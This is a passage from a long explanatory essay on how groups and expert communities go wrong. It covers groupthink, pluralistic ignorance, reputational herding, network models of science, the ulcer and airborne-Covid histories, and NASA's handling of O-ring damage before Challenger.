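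Popular usage is much broader. Aldag has found people blaming groupthink for the Salem witch trials, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and Brexit, and official inquiries have used the term too. Some writers use it to mean only seeking agreement too eagerly, a danger that psychologists had described decades before Janis. Others use it for anything a group did before a bad outcome, so it applies to every failed decision and can't explain why any of them failed.

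### The case for keeping the theory

Defenders can fairly reply that hardly anyone has tested the theory as Janis stated it. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in its first 25 years. Most experiments gave imaginary problems to temporary groups of students, who are poor stand-ins for a president's advisers facing a war. Turner and colleagues argue that in many of these experiments the members never came to see themselves as a group.

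A full test of groupthink theory would have to be very large. If each of the seven antecedents were either present or absent, there would be 2⁷, or 128, combinations, and testing each with only ten groups of four people would take 5,120 participants. Rose (2011) concluded in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables. Without more testing, the theory can't be refuted outright, but nobody has good grounds for presenting the whole sequence as established either.

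Esser defends the theory more modestly. He thinks it is too early to judge whether it is true, and values it mainly for the testable ideas it has produced. Marceline Kroon and colleagues, for example, found that groups whose members expected to be held accountable had more trouble agreeing but made better and less risky decisions. Turner and colleagues found that groups under the conditions for groupthink made better decisions if they had an excuse for doing badly. They suggest that members try to protect a favourable image of the group, which would explain why a threat to that image does harm. These ideas could be right even if Janis's sequence is wrong.

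### What a diagnosis would require

Janis wrote in 1989 that to diagnose groupthink, an investigator had to find practically all of the eight symptoms, along with the antecedents and the resulting defects in decision-making. Few real cases are likely to meet this standard, since the symptoms do not reliably occur together. An investigator could make the weaker claim that the wish for agreement led a particular group to neglect evidence, but that claim would still need support.

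The most useful evidence is what members wrote down before they knew the result. Schlesinger's memorandum proves that he had strong objections at the time, whereas a memoir might exaggerate them. The investigator must then establish why someone kept quiet. People may do so because they fear the leader, have something to gain, or assume that colleagues know better, rather than because they want to preserve unity. Even Schlesinger's silence is ambiguous because of Robert Kennedy's warning. Janis recommended listing every known sequence of causes that could have produced the outcome and checking which one fits the evidence. In 1993, Aldag and Fuller knew of no study of groupthink that had done this, and they warned that the true cause may not be on the list.

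It also has to be plausible that speaking up would have changed the decision. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion in front of Kennedy's advisers, and the president moved on to the next item without asking for their reactions. Finally, the investigator needs to compare the decision with others that went well, preferably by the same group, and ideally using assessors who have not been told the outcomes.

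The evidence suggests that groupthink explains only part of the Bay of Pigs decision. Several people in or near the White House had doubts that the group never properly discussed, and pressure to support the president was one reason. But the facts most likely to have stopped the invasion were about the swamp around the landing site and how unlikely an uprising was. The CIA planners who understood those problems kept quiet because they wanted the invasion to go ahead, not to preserve harmony with Kennedy's advisers.

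## Why do people keep silent about what they privately believe?

An adviser who keeps quiet in meetings, as Arthur Schlesinger did before the Bay of Pigs, may think everyone else is convinced, which researchers call pluralistic ignorance. Or he may know that others have doubts but fear displeasing the president, which is preference falsification. He may also expect a mistake the whole group makes to damage his reputation less than a mistake of his own, which is reputational herding. All three look the same to others in the meeting, but telling members what their colleagues privately think directly addresses only pluralistic ignorance.

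### Misjudging what others think

The psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced the term pluralistic ignorance in 1931. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes a survey in which Katz found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. The members still consistently voted to keep minorities out, because those in favour of admitting them believed they were outnumbered.

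Such mistakes can arise because people explain the same behaviour differently in themselves and in others. A confused student keeps her hand down for fear of asking a stupid question, but assumes her classmates keep theirs down because they understand the lecture. In larger groups, people see only some of the members, and often the most extreme are the most visible. Miller cites research on prisons where the most hardline guards and inmates tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, and both guards and inmates came to overestimate how hostile their own side was to the other.

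In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of Princeton students' attitudes to drinking. Students thought they were less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student was, which cannot be true of students on average. Over a semester, women's attitudes did not move towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, but men's did, so a shared mistake about what a group thinks can become partly true.

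### Hiding one's own view

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, treats it as a trade-off in which people gain rewards and avoid punishment by saying what others want to hear, but suffer psychologically for compromising their integrity.

People can falsify their preferences without misjudging what others think. Suppose every director of the water company knows that all the others think the housing contract is foolish, but the chair dismisses anyone who says so. They will all vote for the contract.

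People can also misjudge what others think when nobody is hiding a view. In *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, Ross and Wang (2025) point out that a student who drinks heavily because she wrongly thinks everyone does may have no opinion about how much students ought to drink, and so no view to hide. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) use a mathematical model to show that a gap can open between what people think and what others believe they think even if everybody speaks honestly, because people may change their own minds faster than they revise their beliefs about others.

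### Preferring to be wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers may ignore their own information and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations. According to *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), this argument depends on the assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise.

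Suppose half of all consultants are able. On each question, the able ones share the same evidence, which is right three times in four, while the others have evidence no better than a coin toss. No consultant knows which type she is. Two of them report in turn on whether a well is safe, and the client later learns the answer. If both report what their evidence suggests, the client should judge the second consultant as follows:

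| Result | Probability that the second consultant is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 64% |
| Only the second right | 50% |
| Both wrong | 50% |
| Only the second wrong | 17% |

Two able consultants would never disagree, so if two consultants do disagree, at least one of them is not able, and people will suspect the one who was wrong. If both are wrong, they may both be able but have shared misleading evidence.

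The second consultant therefore does best to agree with the first. If the client expects her to copy, agreement reveals nothing about her and leaves her reputation at 50 per cent. Disagreement leaves it at 50 per cent if she is right and reduces it to 17 per cent if she is wrong. She should copy even if she has extra evidence, unknown to the client, that the first consultant is probably wrong. In an information cascade, by contrast, people copy because they think the earlier choices are probably right.

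This can happen without either of the other mechanisms. If the second consultant's evidence contradicts the first's, the two cancel out and leave her undecided, with no contrary opinion to falsify. She also knows what the first consultant thinks. The client still loses her evidence. The incentive would weaken if the client also paid her for accuracy, or if able consultants made independent errors, because her reputation would then depend only on whether she was right.

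### How one person can decide whether ten speak

Whether people who hide their views ever speak up can depend on very small differences between them. Suppose ten employees privately oppose a plan. One will speak whatever the others do, another will speak once one person has spoken, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The first person speaks, which prompts the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

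If the person who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, the first person still speaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a secret survey would find unanimous opposition to the plan in both groups. Yet the manager of the original group faces a revolt, while the manager of the second hears only one objector, who looks like a crank. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed threshold models of this kind in 1978.

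Kuran's model explains where the thresholds come from. Let x be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition over the government, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of the public that openly supports the opposition. In the simplest version, the social reward for joining a side equals its share of public support, and the reward for integrity, which has the same weight, equals how strongly the person privately favours that side. The total reward is S + x for supporting the opposition and (1 − S) + (1 − x) for supporting the government, so a person joins the opposition when S is greater than 1 − x. Someone with x = 0.8 joins once more than a fifth of the public has, while someone with x = 0.3, who prefers the government, holds out until more than 70 per cent have joined. She then falsifies her preferences in the other direction, supporting the opposition in public while still preferring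 the government.

### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

Kuran developed this theory from the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini publicly predicted the monarchy's collapse but told close associates that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. The Shah left Iran the following month.

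Kuran later gave the same explanation for the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe. People who hid their dislike of communist governments misled one another about the chances of a successful uprising. A protester in Leipzig knew her own opinion, but not how many others shared it or how many people each of them needed to see protesting before joining in. Even an accurate secret poll of opinions would not have told her those thresholds. In the office example, the outcome depends on one person's threshold, which she may not know herself until she has to decide.

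This also explains why such revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the government falls, people who hid their grievances reveal them, and its former supporters have reason to claim they had some too. Historians then have plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could see beforehand.

Kuran's theory is difficult to test, because nobody can observe people's thresholds directly, and it fits both a regime that collapses suddenly and one that seems secure for decades. A collapse that seems to result from a small hidden change may also have a large public cause. In 1989, the Soviet government made it clear that it would not send troops to save its allies, which reduced the danger of protest for everyone at once. The theory can treat this as a fall in many people's thresholds, but a minor spark is then less necessary to explain the collapse.

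Expecting more people to act can also make someone less willing to join them, which is the opposite of what threshold models assume. Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues told students in Hong Kong how many of their peers planned to join an anti-authoritarian march. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to go, presumably because they thought they were not needed.

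Ross and Wang think that how fast a norm changes is a clue to what kept it in place. Norms that depend on preference falsification tend to collapse suddenly, because each person who speaks makes it safer for the next to speak. Norms that depend only on people misjudging each other tend to fade slowly, as heavy drinking among American students has done. This is a rough guide, since a widely believed announcement could correct a misjudgement quickly.

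### How often people misjudge one another

In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed 81 papers that measured people's beliefs about others in settings outside the laboratory, and included 53 in their main analysis. They counted a belief as correct if it was within half a standard deviation of the truth. More than half of respondents were correct on only a fifth of the beliefs studied. On almost half of the beliefs, at least two and a half times as many people erred on one side of the truth as on the other.

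Published studies may exaggerate how common such errors are, because researchers have more reason to study and report beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Many of the errors also aren't pluralistic ignorance, because they concern outsiders, such as immigrants or supporters of a rival party. People judged members of their own group more accurately.

### Does correcting the mistake change behaviour?

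For a 2020 experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many similar men agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, then offered all of them the chance to sign their wives up for a job-search service. Men who had learned the figure were more likely to sign their wives up, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

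*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found much less effect from telling people what others believe. In a survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries, participants on average underestimated the share of their compatriots who thought human activity was at least partly responsible for climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then told half the participants the true figure for their country. Among those who themselves thought humans were responsible, this did not increase willingness to change their lifestyle or support for government action. Their willingness to express an opinion about climate change rose by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is small enough that the true effect could be zero.

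People seem to have only partly believed the figure, which is one possible explanation. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, those who saw the true figure of 88 per cent gave an average estimate of 73 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for those who did not see it.

These two results only partly fit the larger literature. Bursztyn and Yang found that corrections moved beliefs in the intended direction in all but one of the studies they compared, and at least halfway to the truth in about 40 per cent of those where they could measure this. Behaviour was harder to change. In about a third of studies, the correction moved more than 10 per cent of the people who were not already acting in the intended way, and nearly all of these studies measured behaviour immediately afterwards. Geiger and colleagues also measured outcomes immediately but found almost no effect, while the Saudi experiment had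 effects that lasted for months, so the timing of measurement can't fully explain why the results differ.

It seems to matter more whether the mistaken belief was what held people back. A Saudi husband who feared other men's disapproval learned that most of them approved of what he was considering. A Brazilian who learns that most Brazilians accept the causes of climate change still doesn't know whether they would give up driving, and she may never have feared disapproval for giving it up herself. Another obstacle, Bursztyn and Yang suggest, is that people can replace one reason with another. Someone who learns that immigrants commit fewer crimes than he thought may still oppose immigration because he believes that they take jobs.

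### How strictly a society enforces its norms

Gavrilets and colleagues argue that the best remedy depends on whether a culture is "tight", with strict norms and costly dissent, or "loose", with more tolerance of deviation. In their model, each person can publicly support a new norm, support the old one or stay silent. Silence is worth 0, and supporting the new norm is worth

b − c + k₁y + k₂z

Here b is the material benefit of the new norm, c is the cost of speaking, y is the person's attitude, and z is her estimate of the average attitude. Both y and z range from −1 (the old norm) to 1 (the new norm). The weight k₁ measures how much she cares about being true to herself, and k₂ how much she cares about what others think. In tight cultures, k₁ is lower and k₂ is higher.

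For example, suppose b and c are both 0.2, and a woman favours the new norm (y = 0.5) but thinks most people oppose it (z = −0.3). In a loose culture, with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.3, speaking up is worth 0.41 to her, so she speaks. In a tight culture, with k₁ = 0.3 and k₂ = 1, it is worth −0.15, and supporting the old norm is worth even less, so she stays silent. If anonymity or legal protection removed the downside of speaking (c = 0), speaking up would be worth 0.05 and she would speak.

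In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, private attitudes in loose cultures respond quickly to the benefits of a new norm, but beliefs about others lag behind, so pluralistic ignorance rises sharply and then falls. It lasts longer in tight cultures. They therefore recommend advertising the new norm's benefits and publishing accurate polls in loose cultures, and making it safer to speak in tight ones.

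Their advice about information is less secure than their advice about safety. If the woman in the tight culture believed that the average attitude was 0.5, speaking up would be worth 0.65, so a correction she trusted would affect her more than free speech would. In the model, beliefs change slowly in tight cultures because people there give little weight to what others do in public, which may be mere conformity. A trustworthy secret poll might avoid that problem. Gavrilets and colleagues chose the differences between cultures on theoretical grounds and have not yet estimated them from data. Geiger and colleagues note that existing theories give reasons to expect corrections to work either better or worse in tight cultures.

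### Whether the surveys measure real mistakes

All this evidence relies on comparing what people say about themselves with what they say about others, but people may falsify their survey answers too. Suppose 60 per cent of a population supports a policy, 80 per cent tell the interviewer that they do, and the average guess of others' support is 60 per cent. The guesses are right, but they look 20 points too low when compared with the survey answers. Bursztyn and Yang report that this problem affected research on social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers in Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong checked for it and concluded that it was not a major concern in their studies.

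Errors can also come from the way people handle numbers, since they tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. Geiger and colleagues asked participants to estimate how their compatriots' views on climate change were split among five answers, with the shares adding up to 100 per cent. Someone with no idea might give each answer 20 per cent, which puts the two answers blaming humans at 40 per cent combined. Brazilians' average estimate for those two answers was 67 per cent, roughly what results from averaging the true figure, weighted at 57 per cent, with this blind guess, weighted at 43 per cent. In China, people underestimated the share choosing the most popular answer, that humans are partly responsible, by 29 percentage points. They overestimated the share who think humans are mainly responsible by 17 points, which is hard to explain if they simply thought their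 compatriots were sceptics.

Bursztyn and Yang found little sign of this problem across the literature. People were no more accurate when the true figure was near the middle of the scale, and their errors were about as large whether or not researchers paid them for accuracy. The errors also fell too heavily on one side of the truth to be random. This evidence makes it unlikely that misjudgements of others are generally measurement artefacts, but those in a particular survey still could be. In the climate study, part of the gap may come from people's difficulty with percentages, and correcting that would give them little reason to act differently.

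## Can a scientific community settle on a false answer?

Scientists usually publish their evidence, so a scientific field should avoid many of the errors that arise when people stay silent or see only each other's choices. It can still settle on a false answer if its members stop collecting the evidence that would correct them. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to show how this can happen even when researchers share all their results and draw the right conclusions from them.

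### How sharing results can mislead a field

In the model, medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Each researcher uses the treatment she currently thinks is better, then revises her opinion by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Results from the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one.

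Zollman gives an example with four researchers, two of whom think the new treatment is probably better and try it. The new treatment is better, but both get discouraging results, each of which has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | If she sees both results | If she sees only her own |
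|---|---|---|---|
| A (uses the old treatment) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B (uses the old treatment) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C (tries the new treatment) | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D (tries the new treatment) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If all four see both results, they all abandon the new treatment and so produce no further evidence that could bring them back to it. If D sees only her own result, she keeps using the new treatment and may well discover that it is better. The chance that both trials give misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so the group doesn't need extraordinary bad luck to abandon the better treatment.

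Unlike people in an information cascade, these researchers see all the evidence, and it does make the new treatment look worse. Their belief fits their pooled evidence, so they have failed as a group only if somebody had a duty to keep testing. In the terms of the independence thesis, each researcher is rational but the group gets stuck.

In this model, wrongly abandoning the new treatment is the only permanent mistake, because researchers who abandon it stop producing evidence about it. Those who wrongly adopt it keep producing evidence and eventually go back to the old treatment.

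Zollman simulated groups of different sizes, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In a cycle, each researcher hears only from two neighbours. A wheel adds one researcher who is in contact with everyone, and a complete network connects everyone to everyone else. At every group size he tried, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. He then tested every possible network of three to six people. In the six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched treatments in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

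### A narrow range of hard problems

In these simulations, the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran them with other values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* For ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network is less than two percentage points when the new treatment works 51 per cent of the time, and it disappears at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also benefit less from the cycle. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network finds the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, after 20 rounds on average, while the cycle always finds it but takes 1,977 rounds.

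Telling a success rate of 50.1 per cent from one of 50 per cent with ordinary statistical confidence would take about a million patients, but only about 1,600 if the higher rate were 52.5 per cent. With large trials, then, sharing results does harm mainly when the treatments are so similar that choosing the wrong one means one fewer success per thousand patients. With smaller trials, sharing can also do harm when the treatments differ more, because a short run of bad luck is more likely to mislead researchers.

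Even for hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than keeping researchers apart. Some researchers could be stubborn or keep trying both treatments, or the field could require a certain amount of data before anyone abandons a theory. All of these let researchers use everyone's results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, complete networks do better than cycles once researchers experiment enough on their own. But in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022), Wu and O'Connor point out that whatever keeps a field diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

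Other recent models also give no general reason to prefer isolation. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) proves that either a sparse, star-shaped network or a complete one can be best, depending on what information people have. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulates scientists who learn from their most successful colleagues. The more strongly they tend to do this, the better the worst quarter of theories becomes and the worse the best quarter becomes, while the average barely changes. On more complex problems, the theories perform worse but look just as successful to the scientists, so a field may get no warning that it is going wrong.

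### Stomach ulcers

The best-known historical example of Zollman's effect concerns peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the usual story, doctors in the early twentieth century were divided over whether acid or bacteria caused them. Then in 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomach linings, but he had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Research on a bacterial cause stopped until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that *Helicobacter pylori* was the main cause of ulcers.

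In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann tested this story by searching English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Of 162 papers, 145 mentioned acid, but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those did so in passing. The field had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. In a wider search of PubMed, a medical database, a word beginning with "bacter" appeared in 10 of 2,579 records on peptic ulcers from 1943–53 and 13 of 3,251 from 1954–64. That is about 0.4 per cent in both periods, so there is no sign that interest in bacteria collapsed after 1954.

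The searches left out other languages and probably missed some relevant papers. They also can't show whether Palmer discouraged people who would otherwise have revived the theory. But supporters of the usual story had never produced comparable evidence for it.

Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons why doctors lost interest in bacteria. Edward Rosenow had blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and advised surgeons to remove the source of infection. Others could not replicate his results, and his treatment was dangerous. In the 1940s, surgeons began treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which worked. Doctors also blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Many thought ulcers had several causes, so unlike the researchers in the model, they were not choosing between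 two rival theories.

Palmer's mistake also differs from the kind Zollman modelled. If bad luck spoils one trial, the next will probably be better, but any number of further studies with Palmer's stain would have repeated his error. Less communication would not have prevented this, though more attention to other people's work might have. A. S. Freedberg and L. E. Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and warned, in a paper Palmer cited, that this method of staining was unsuitable.

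The model fits the history in one respect, because treatments that reduced acid did not test the bacterial theory, and doctors could use them for decades without learning that they were missing the main cause. But evidence of bacteria stops arriving in the model, while researchers continued to report bacteria in the stomach both before and after 1954. Most assumed that the bacteria had arrived by accident or had settled in an existing ulcer.

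### Was Covid-19 airborne?

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It called claims to the contrary misinformation and made an exception only for certain medical procedures. WHO held that the virus spread through contaminated surfaces and droplets that soon fell to the ground. Later research showed that people often catch it by inhaling aerosols, particles small enough to float in the air. The difference affects which precautions work, because ventilation does little against droplets that fall within a metre or two, and cleaning surfaces does little against aerosols. In *How Covid-19 spreads*, Greenhalgh blames mistaken early accounts of transmission for a flawed policy response with tragic consequences.

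*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the mistake to Charles Chapin, an American public health official. In an influential 1910 book, Chapin argued that most infections spread by contact or at close range. He was opposing the ancient theory that bad air causes disease, and he complained that people would not take care to avoid contact while they believed the air was infectious. He knew of experiments in which germs had floated for hours, but he thought large droplets better explained why people infect those close to them.

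Infection at close range is poor evidence for droplets, because aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. Alexander Langmuir, who later led epidemiology at what became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), made the same mistake. He and his colleagues reduced crowding in military barracks, found that fewer soldiers fell ill, and took this as support for droplets. Both theories predict that result, so it gave no reason to favor droplets.

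Health agencies also put the boundary between droplets and aerosols in the wrong place. In the 1930s, the engineer William Wells and the physician Mildred Wells distinguished drops that reach the ground before they dry from smaller ones that dry first and stay in the air. They put the boundary at about 100 micrometres, but WHO and others later used 5 micrometres. Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) explain in *How did we get here* that this figure does not match the physics of how particles travel. It probably comes from research, known to Langmuir, showing that particles smaller than 5 micrometres can reach the deepest parts of the lung, which is a poor guide to which particles float. By the standard formula for small spheres in still air, a 5-micrometre droplet takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, while a 100-micrometre droplet takes about five seconds.

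The droplet theory also faced a lower standard of proof than the airborne theory. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, William Wells and his colleagues piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three a month became infected, but none did in a control group whose air had passed under ultraviolet light. They published the result in 1962. Nobody had demanded similar evidence before classifying tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox as droplet diseases.

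### What people could have known in March 2020

There was already some evidence of airborne spread when WHO made its statement. In Wuhan, far fewer staff caught the virus once hospitals took full precautions against airborne infection. Researchers had found the virus's genetic material on air vents in hospital rooms, and an article in the medical journal *JAMA* explained that a warm cloud of breath can carry droplets of all sizes for many metres.

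None of this was conclusive. Masks that filter out aerosols also block droplets, and genetic material on a vent may come from virus that can no longer infect anyone. Contact tracers could establish who had been near whom, but not which particles had carried the infection. Many people also shared a room with an infected person and stayed well, which seemed to count against airborne spread. Researchers now explain this by large differences in how much virus infected people breathe out. In March, the evidence showed that airborne spread was plausible but unproven. WHO could reasonably have declined to call it the main route, but had no good grounds for calling the claim that it occurred misinformation.

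In July 2020, 239 scientists wrote an open letter asking health agencies to recognise airborne transmission. WHO changed its position slowly. It conceded that such spread was possible but unlikely, began to promote ventilation in November 2020, and in April 2021 described aerosols as important without using the word "airborne". Around that time, a senior official told an interviewer that WHO promoted ventilation because the virus could be airborne, but avoided the word. By then at least, WHO's public language lagged behind what some of its staff thought. A WHO web page finally used the word in December 2021.

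WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) abandoned the size boundary. It uses the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of any size and describes two ways they spread through the air. In airborne transmission, people inhale them, at short or long range. In direct deposition, they land on someone's mouth, nose or eyes. Four public health agencies, including the American and Chinese CDCs, agreed to the new terms. The participants did not agree on everything, and WHO said it needed more research before changing its guidance on infection control.

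The best-supported explanation is that experts inherited the error. Many had learned the same rule, so their agreement added little to the evidence for it. Information also passed poorly between fields. Aerosol scientists understood how particles float, but infection-control specialists wrote much of the guidance. Neither problem resembles Zollman's, and more contact between the two groups would probably have helped.

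There is less evidence for other explanations. The epidemiologist May Chu, in comments on Nature's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), says that WHO tends to be conservative because it fears publishing something that later proves wrong. That may explain why WHO was slow to change its position, but a cautious organisation would not have begun by flatly denying that COVID was airborne. Jimenez and colleagues mention groupthink and the cost of ventilation and respirators, but they offer no record of WHO's internal discussions to establish either explanation. Their history and Randall and colleagues' also come largely from scientists who had argued for airborne spread, so both may be too unsympathetic to WHO's reasons.

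### When to trust a scientific consensus

None of this is a good reason to side with dissenters in general. Radomski and colleagues say that fields rarely reject or ignore a correct theory prematurely, and their most prominent examples are the bacterial theory of ulcers, Mendel's genetics and continental drift. A good theory usually keeps some supporters, so the result is a controversy rather than a false consensus. Their list can include only errors that somebody later corrected, so there are probably others, but that doesn't help anyone identify the few dissenters who are right.

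Many of WHO's critics in 2020 were specialists in how particles move through air, which was the point in dispute. Someone who wanted to follow expert opinion had to decide which experts to follow, and could not assume that an agency's official position reflected agreement among the people who had studied the question most closely.

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén asks what makes agreement among experts trustworthy and argues that experts should reach their professional verdicts without relying on one another's. To answer the objection that a colleague's opinion is evidence and seems irrational to ignore, he distinguishes what an expert believes from what she accepts when she speaks as an expert. A doctor giving a second opinion may privately take the first doctor's diagnosis into account, but the patient wants her assessment of the symptoms and test results alone. Autonomous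 experts can still share evidence and arguments, provided that each evaluates them for herself.

His argument compares two groups of experts who are equally likely, one by one, to accept a hypothesis. The groups are also equally likely to accept it unanimously if it is true. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that everyone accepts the hypothesis by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. By Bayes's rule,

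P(true, given that all accept) = P(true) × P(all accept, given that it is true) / P(all accept)

The two groups differ only in the last term, which is smaller for the less dependent group because that group agrees on false hypotheses less often. Its agreement is therefore better evidence.

For example, suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and each of three experts would accept it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false.

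| How the experts decide | All accept it if it is true | All accept it if it is false | Probability that it is true once all accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They often defer to one another | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| They defer less | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| They decide separately, with independent errors | 51% | 3% | 95% |

The first two rows meet Dellsén's conditions. The third does not, because its experts are less likely to agree on a true hypothesis. Their agreement is still the most reliable, but it is also the rarest. Dellsén accepts that autonomy may slow or reduce agreement, and in an epidemic that may be too great a drawback.

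Autonomy has an advantage over the isolation in Zollman's model, because researchers still see one another's results. But it would not have helped his four researchers, since each already judges the evidence for herself. It also would not have helped pathologists who examined Palmer's slides separately, because they would all have relied on the same unsuitable stain.

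## How did NASA come to accept a danger it had measured?

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found that seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas, and blamed them for the accident. The doctors who overlooked the cause of ulcers had mostly stopped looking for bacteria, but NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known about damage to these seals for more than four years and had measured it in thousandths of an inch.

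### How damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty shielded them from the heat. The designers expected hot gas never to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, so the backup ring could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the problem was serious, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the same basic joint.

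| Date | What engineers found | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | did not mention it at the next flight's top-level review |
| 1982 | tests showed that the backup ring might not work once the joint opened | listed the joint as "Criticality 1", a single point whose failure could destroy the shuttle, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
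| February 1984 | erosion in two joints | accepted it, because the predicted maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, gas got past a first ring and heated the second | accepted it, citing short exposure and the backup ring |
| April 1985 | a first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and the second eroded too | imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row |
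| December 1985 | Thiokol was still looking for a solution | asked Thiokol to propose closing the problem, which the tracking system listed as closed five days before Challenger's launch |

NASA had a reason for each decision to keep flying, but the reasons were often weak. The safety margin in 1984 was only about 5 per cent. The loss in April 1985 was more than twice the maximum that the latest model predicted. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this also cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, replied that a leak test at too low a pressure had missed a faulty seal, and that testing at higher pressure would prevent a repeat. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and gas could reach the rings through them. As Marshall raised the test pressure for nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights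 with damage at those joints rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88 per cent.

NASA also took each safe return as evidence that the damage was harmless. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Even if every flight had a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would have a 29 per cent chance of all returning safely.

Some engineers were alarmed. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in a memo that a similar failure in a joint between segments could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October, a report by his colleague Robert Ebeling on the slow search for a solution began with the word "HELP!" Between these two warnings, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on all the earlier damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying.

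### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Cold stiffens rubber, so a cold ring fills the gap more slowly as the joint opens. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

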